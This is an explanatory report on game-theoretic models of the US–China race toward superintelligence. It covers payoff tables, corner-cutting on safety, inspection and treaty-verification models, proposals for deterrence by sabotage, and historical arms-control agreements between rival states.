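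In the first game, a government that fully believed its rival's promise would still gain 0.20 by breaking its own. Rules would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 0.20 for racing. In the second game, each government wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to, so the rules mainly have to make that expectation reasonable, though not certain. With C at 4, A should restrain if it thinks B is at least 63 percent likely to do the same. The threshold is 94 percent when C is 2.5 and 27 percent when C is 10, so governments that fear a catastrophe more need less trust in each other to restrain.

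Researchers disagree about which game best describes the rivalry between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. Americans who want to race typically assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, a race increases the danger of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI, so a state that puts survival first should prefer to cooperate.

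The research organisation RAND has published two reports on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) allows for both games. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), it finds that stable cooperation becomes possible once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a US–China game could create conditions for cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but it assumes that states value relative capability above safety. The disagreement is mostly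 about what governments want, and formal models can't settle that.

### Cutting corners to win

In both tables a state either races or doesn't, but real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and most later work starts from its model. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.7, for example, it succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

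Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team therefore weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance that its own victory ends in disaster. When μ is small, teams have similar capabilities, and a small cut in safety is enough to overtake the others. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

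| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These figures are meaningful only relative to one another, because they depend on an arbitrary scale for capability and safety. Enmity raises the risk, and so do extra teams in most cases. More surprisingly, information raises it too. A team that knows nothing about its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When every team knows all capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second team, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to full safety. The leader therefore takes larger risks when its nearest rival is closer.

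Teams in the model cannot choose to stop, and a team never loses more from a disaster than it would gain by winning. The model therefore leaves out the states in the second payoff table, which regard a catastrophe as several times worse than victory is good.

### Knowing how close the rival is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt this model to two states that are building a dangerous military technology. Their main change is to let luck matter, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but no longer certain to. How much more likely depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. If one state scores 0.1 more than the other, its chance of winning is 52 percent at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and over 99 percent at m = 50.

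More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for the states to know each other's capabilities. They may take more care if they learn that they are far apart, but less if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect dominates only when decisiveness is high, above 6 in the case they plot. Below that, the race is safer than one in which each state knows only its own capability. They also find that both states take less care when the loser's work can contribute to a disaster, since each controls only part of the risk.

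The historical examples in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper fit their model unevenly. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on the mistaken estimate, but the United States went on to produce more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the mistake was discovered. Sputnik fits the model better, because President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet launch of October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. Neither episode is an independent test of the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues picked both to illustrate it.

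The size of the gap also affects how the weaker state behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. If this is right, widening the American lead could make China more cautious or more reckless, depending on how much Beijing fears an American victory.

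### Why a bigger catastrophe might not slow the race

It seems natural to expect that governments will slow down if the danger is terrible enough. Tan argues that they won't. In this model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth V. More time for safety research raises π. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, including the one that didn't deploy. If the second state gets nothing from the first one's success, the payoffs are:

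- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment is worth the risk only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because states there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

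Suppose I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 10. States rush to deploy once V passes 2, although deployment isn't worth the risk until V reaches 12. If D doubles, the second threshold rises to 22 and the first stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait for V to reach 22 even with D at 10. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. D does not cancel in that case, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

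A state is more willing to deploy its system if it believes that system is safer than its rival's. In the example above, a state that gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent would deploy at any positive value of V, because it sees its own deployment as protection against its rival's. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

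The algebra is right, but it only compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. That comparison corresponds to the column of the payoff tables where B races. The advantage of racing was constant there too, at 0.425 for every value of C. But in the suicide region a state expects to lose by deploying, so it would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Tan's own payoffs therefore describe a trust game, in which a greater fear of catastrophe does make restraint more attractive to a state that expects restraint from its rival. Tan argues that once a race is under way, a state should assume its rival will accelerate. That may be realistic, but it is an assumption about behaviour and doesn't follow from the payoffs.

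Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The record so far gives this little support, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders with far less compute. Tan expects AGI to be different because it could improve itself, and a short lead might then become permanent. If so, the leads of 2023 to 2026 are a poor guide. But nobody has observed such a takeoff, and Tan doesn't derive one from the model.

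Relaxing the assumption helps little unless the prize is split almost equally. In the example, giving the second state a quarter of the prize raises the value at which states rush to deploy from 2 to 4. Raising it to the planner's 22 would take a share of about 45 percent. Tan's other remedy is a penalty of 2D on any state that deploys an unsafe system, with the money deposited in advance. No authority can collect such a deposit from both the United States and China, and Tan concedes that no one could afford one that large.

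### When it pays to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result, mainly because a pause by one state lowers the danger in its model even if the other state races. The model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that each choose once whether to race or pause. "Pause" here means careful development, not a permanent ban, so a pausing state can still win. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which harms both sides by an amount C, while a pausing state that wins faces no such danger. Two other parameters describe how much the winner gains over the loser and how uncertain the technology is.

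These numbers determine which of four "worlds" the two states end up in. The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to a winner-takes-all race with fairly low uncertainty. The clear leader in the last column would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | C when the states are level | C with a clear leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
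| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, Laggard races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

The pattern comes from how much each side improves its chance of winning by racing while the other pauses. If the states are level, racing raises a state's chance from 50 to 82 percent. A clear leader gains little, from 88 to 97 percent, so it has little reason to race. The laggard's chance more than triples, from 12 to 38 percent, so it must fear catastrophe much more before it will pause. Lower stakes and more uncertainty about the technology shrink the range of conditions in which states race.

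American opponents of a pause are in effect worried about Subversion, in which the United States stops and China doesn't. In the model, that worry is justified for a middle range of C. But if both governments feared a catastrophe enough, a clear American lead would make a joint pause easier to sustain than parity would, because neither side would need to trust the other.

These ranges depend heavily on numbers that the researchers chose. Roussel and colleagues estimated a 15 percent risk by interpolating between expert surveys, some of which asked about extinction and others about bad outcomes more broadly. In the illustration at the start, restraint against a restrained rival is the better choice once C exceeds 2.33. If the risk were 5 percent, C would have to exceed 9, and if it were 30 percent, only 0.67. People who accept the same logic can therefore disagree about whether restraint makes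 sense because they estimate the risk differently.

C is even harder to estimate. It is the loss from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and governments act on their own estimates of both. If A puts C at 4 and B puts it at 1, B races whatever A does, and A, expecting this, races too. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, polls and summits since 2023 that the perceived loss is rising. Even a rising trend would not show whether either government has crossed the threshold, and Hegseth's memorandum, which treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, suggests that the Pentagon has not. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is relevant to how they read the trend, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

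The models by Tan and by Roussel and colleagues each reduce a long race to one decision. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model the race over time. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and that the danger comes from the most advanced technology in existence. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leader goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further. But it goes no further than the point at which the risk outweighs the extra profit even for a firm that imagines its rival standing still. Seeing when a rival stops therefore prevents an endless race, as long as the danger eventually outgrows the profits.

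In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then let the firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. AI poses no danger while the most capable system is at or below the level that safety research can handle, and the danger grows as the leader moves beyond that level. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

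The result depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing lets them grow faster than safety research by 1 − g, and even after each firm's gains have eaten into the other's profits, the extra growth is worth the risk.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the trust game.
- Above (1 − g)α, a world in which everyone always races is no longer stable. A firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

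If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain and the technology safer, though it doesn't always eliminate the racing outcome.

When one firm is ahead, pacing means that the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. Only the leader's technology determines the danger, so the leader's pause reduces it and the follower's progress doesn't add to it. The follower also hurries because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety research does. If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait at all, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger in the meantime.

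Whether the leader should wait for its rival to catch up depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that waits for a rival that will race forever earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races on. Waiting is a mistake in that case, though it earns only 1.5 percent less. The same wait is worthwhile if the rival will slow down after catching up.

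Between the United States and China, this kind of pacing would begin with the Americans letting their lead disappear. Export controls are meant to do nearly the opposite, and a president would find it hard to defend. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, and they say only that the results might apply to competition between the two countries. Pacing would be more attractive to a government that also counted lost lives, but could be less attractive to one that valued its lead for military reasons. The result also assumes that each side can see the other's progress, and a delay in detecting hidden work makes pacing harder to sustain.

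### Who is racing?

The models of states treat each one as a single decision-maker with settled aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since an American administration also plays a game against the other party, with a presidential election every four years. A president may suffer over two years from a policy that is good for the country over 20. The missile build-up of the 1960s is another reason to be cautious about the simplification, because American production kept rising after officials knew that they were ahead.

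Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the number of competitors is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect to lose. If American companies are mainly racing each other, a model whose only players are the United States and China leaves out the main competition.

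A government can change its own companies' payoffs by taxing, fining or licensing them, but nobody can do the same to two sovereign states. Congress could therefore, at least in principle, solve a prisoner's dilemma among Californian laboratories. It may refuse to do so if it fears that China would benefit, in which case the contest between states keeps the domestic one going.

There is also some evidence that people don't weigh risks the way the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played in pairs, each choosing between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. The unsafe option paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but each use raised that player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players took the unsafe option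 about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. They were more likely to take it if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the title's finding is weaker, since being ahead or behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the results need repeating. If they hold up, they give some support to Tan's view that a larger danger doesn't slow a race, but for a different reason, which is that people respond more to their rival than to the odds of a setback. However, each player's setback harmed only that player, so the experiment shows little about how people behave when their own recklessness could ruin both sides.

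## Formal models of whether an agreement would hold

Two governments that sign an agreement may each still be tempted to break it. Whether it holds depends on how likely inspectors are to catch a violation, how much the violator then loses, and whether the other side still has time to respond.

### When inspection deters cheating

Suppose that, compared with complying, a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L), so a state that maximizes its expected gain will then comply.

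If G is 10 and L is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20 percent, so inspectors can miss almost four in five violations and still deter cheating. If G is 40 and L is 10, they have to catch more than 80 percent. A pact on superintelligence could easily resemble the second case, because the gain from cheating may be enormous and no court can punish the United States or China.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for arms control treaties, then adds false alarms, which make compliance harder to secure. If a state is sure to comply, inspecting it produces only the occasional false accusation. Inspectors who can choose each time whether to inspect would therefore rather not, and once they stop, the state would rather cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspectors to commit publicly, in advance, to inspecting every time. This is a good argument for writing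 inspections into a treaty instead of leaving them to anyone's discretion.

Detection also has to come soon enough to be useful. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time" to such models, meaning the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. In an AI agreement, the critical time may get shorter even while everyone is complying.

### An agreement with a clock

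Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader.

Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps the follower less as the gap narrows, and near the end the follower has to rely almost entirely on its own slower research. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In a simplified version of the model, the follower needs (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead to catch up, where u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the multiple is about 2, so a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up.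 Nobody has measured diffusion's real share. The 12 months is an input to the model, because Gan chose the share to fit a catch-up time suggested by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Suppose both countries agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months but continue safety research and keep installing chips. Their compute doubles every six months, and research goes twice as fast with four times the compute, so their research capacity doubles every year. A breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint, therefore takes less time the later it begins. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that waits two years needs only 5.74 months. The response window, which is the time the other side has to react before the breakout becomes decisive, shrinks by about half over those two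 years, even though nobody has cheated and the visible gap hasn't changed.

Gan then assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are racing again. Compared with complying, a country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. Under the inspection condition, the chance of detection within the response window must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

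In the model, monitoring finds evidence of a breakout at random times, and the countries can pay for more frequent findings. If m is the average number of findings a month and w is the window in months, the chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A shorter window requires a higher m for the same chance of detection, and monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will sign if monitoring costs more than that.

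| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average wait for a finding that still deters (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Below the gain of 1.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. Even before month 18.9, the model shows only that cooperation could last, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome throughout.

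Deterrence at 32 percent is also weaker than it may sound, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's numbers, the most monitoring that the two countries would pay for at the start catches only about 49 percent of breakouts in time. That would deter a government that calculates the odds as the model assumes, but it would protect little against one that misjudged them.

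### What moves the date

The next table shows the last month in which the countries could sustain an agreement if one part of the example were different. "Never" means they could not sustain one even at the start.

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
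| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |

Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement hold almost until its scheduled end. After month 31.8, the pause would expire before a breakout could succeed. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In the example, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe during a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, so each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to spend more on inspectors. The inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the research still helps as long as the unit cost of monitoring rises by less than about 27 percent.

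When rivals are more equal, a cheating follower can catch up sooner, because a follower with plenty of compute doesn't depend on diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. A follower that has the leader's compute but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the rivals are also equally capable, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, so the pact can hold only if a short lead isn't decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation is impossible from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring makes a pact possible again with the follower that catches up in 4.4 months, so cheaper inspection matters most between near equals.

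The American advantage in compute would thus make an agreement easier to sustain. In Gan's main example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. That isn't absurd today, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest American training run of 2025 used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, though a single run is a small part of a country's research. The example would fit less well if China made enough chips of its own.

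Gan's model gives some support to people who want to preserve the American lead. Gan calculates that halving diffusion, for example through better security at the laboratories, would add 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, and that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months. Either measure would make a pact safer for the leader to sign. But Gan leaves out the costs of these measures and any response to them, such as China's effort to replace American chips, which would shorten the catch-up time if it succeeded.

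A large lead can also weaken the follower's commitment. If both countries expect the leader to have a 60 percent share of control after a race, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so cooperation ends after 2.9 months. A pact that locked in a large American advantage might therefore leave ample time to catch China cheating but give China little reason to comply.

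### How far to trust the numbers

The 18.9-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast for a real treaty. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the example's values for survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. The dates are very sensitive to such assumptions. The game assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. When Gan substitutes the risks from the paper's own simulation of AI development, 2.3 and 80 percent, the agreement cannot hold at first. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate a breakout than restart, and the follower knows it. Safety research makes the threat to restart believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, it can hold for only 0.1 months because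 a pause brings less benefit.

The definition of a decisive breakout matters just as much. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, though, a follower that cheats from the first day and overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months still finishes second, because it has no one to learn from once it is ahead. The breakout therefore gains the follower nothing if only finishing first counts.

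The main result, that the window shrinks, is more robust than the dates because it requires only that compute keeps growing while the models stay the same, and that a cheater can use the new chips. It is a serious problem for long pauses such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but a pact that also limited new chips would address the cause. The paper's own suggestions include requiring faster detection as the pause goes on and scheduling an earlier restart.

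The model makes generous assumptions about inspections. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the only cost is money. Gan leaves out the security risk that inspectors will learn something useful to the rival's armed forces or laboratories, which could make a government refuse inspections that it could easily afford.

The safety benefit of a pause is also uncertain. In the simulation, a joint pause of 24 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the same pause cuts the chance only to 79 percent.

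### Enforcement by threatened sabotage

In Gan's model, a cheater's only punishment is that its rival starts racing again. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher kind of enforcement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, and they want the fear of sabotage to deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

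In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney set out the reasoning for a case where the United States is ahead. Superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so both hold back. This requires each side to believe the other's threats, but not to trust its good intentions.

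*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or the corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. These cases show that states sabotage projects they fear, but they are less informative about two nuclear powers at peace, because Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, and the Allies were already fighting Germany.

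*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to reassure its rival by signaling, before it gains a decisive advantage, that it would not use that advantage against the rival's sovereignty. If the rival believes the signal, it has less reason to start a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that such assurances would work. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

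Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three RAND analysts, question whether sabotage would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. This makes L very small in the inspection condition. If G is 40 and L is 1, sabotage has to succeed 98 percent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. They argue that such a rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it toward safer ones. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that MAIM would prevent a race.

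The objection is weaker if both sides hold back, because a cheater then also loses its rival's restraint. Suppose that in Gan's example, sabotage leaves a cheater with a payoff of 0.6, the same as a state that stands still while its rival advances, instead of the 1.0 it gets from racing. The necessary chance of detection then falls from 32 to 27 percent, and cooperation could last until about month 24. That is about five months longer than without sabotage, provided that the sabotage didn't start a war.

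### Red lines, visibility and escalation

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step toward superintelligence would justify an attack when each is only slightly more alarming than the last. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at AI that carries out AI research with no human involvement, so that each generation of models builds the next. They add that a line needn't be exact to deter an attack. For example, American generals have suggested, without giving a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down the American power grid.

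In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis considers the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja say he fears that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to react. They answer that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. This disagreement is again about the response window, and settling it requires knowing how fast such AI would improve.

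Seeing what the rival is doing may be just as hard. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm, and that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in Washington. A state may lose everything if it misses a breakthrough, or attack for no reason if it mistakes a new commercial cloud service for a superintelligence project. When each side fears the other is about to strike, both have a motive to strike first. Spying can also make the race worse, because the methods that reveal a rival's progress can be used to steal its work.

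Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say the cause is the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that states that can't see each other's progress will be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed warning steps, open data and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They are probably right that the danger exists without their proposal, but that doesn't show the proposal reduces it. A doctrine that treats preventive attacks as legitimate could also make them more common.

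Escalation may be the hardest problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. The United States could also reject MAIM by hiding and fortifying its data centres and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call that risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines, and it would keep an outright American victory possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

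Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attempt to dominate everyone through AI is itself the aggression, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They also reject the nuclear comparison, because MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds and doesn't depend on surviving an attack and retaliating. They believe such disruption is feasible now because leading AI projects need huge data centres that are difficult to hide underground, laboratory security is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

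In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down. But they warn that AI projects could become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, leaving missile strikes as the only threat and making the standoff dangerously unstable. To keep milder threats workable, each country would have to leave its most valuable AI projects exposed, which would also make them easier for thieves and terrorists to reach.

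Hendrycks and Khoja see the threats in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a step toward agreements. States might accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake, and an agreement is more believable if each side can disable a project that violates it. On this view, MAIM would help enforce a treaty rather than replace it, and would need much of the same verification.

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed approaches that rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without interrupting its progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs each side's projects to stay vulnerable, but it could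 help an agreement if it let a country survive being behind for longer. In Gan's example with equal rivals, raising the lead that counts as decisive from 12 to 18 months extends cooperation from month 12.4 to month 22.8.

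## Past agreements between rivals on dangerous technologies

In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements between rival states since 1713, or roughly two every three years. They were only slightly more common than wars between states. Her count includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so limits that rivals chose freely were rarer.

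Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if both limited their arms to the same degree. Yet states spent about 2.2 percent of world output on their armed forces in 2016.

### What inspectors learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state can prove to a rival that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. According to the paper, states often refuse because inspectors would also see things that would help the rival attack, such as the layout of a base or a shortage of ammunition.

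Their model therefore puts two limits on inspection. Inspectors must catch enough violations to deter cheating, which is the condition Avenhaus derived. But if they see too much, their government will gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Suppose inspectors must catch 20 percent of violations to deter cheating, and any inspection thorough enough to catch more than half would also show their government how to win a war. Any detection rate between 20 and 50 percent then works. If cheating becomes so tempting that inspectors must catch 80 percent, no rate works, and both sides keep arming although both would rather stop.

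Without the upper limit, an agreement is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect inspection, a state that starts to arm faces the same response as it would without an agreement, so neither side risks anything by signing. Coe and Vaynman treat the expense of inspection as negligible, but Gan's imaginary pact ends when inspection becomes too expensive.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to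 the invasion of 2003.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. It is harder to judge how severe the problem was in each negotiation, because officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons could claim to be protecting secrets. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* reports that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they expected Moscow to refuse. In the mid-1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence.

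### Technologies with civilian twins

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much harder to control than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors need more access to catch a violation. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these properties, counting some more than once because they changed over time.

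| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements met few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements relied on spying or restricted inspection |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production: narrow agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology: almost no agreements |

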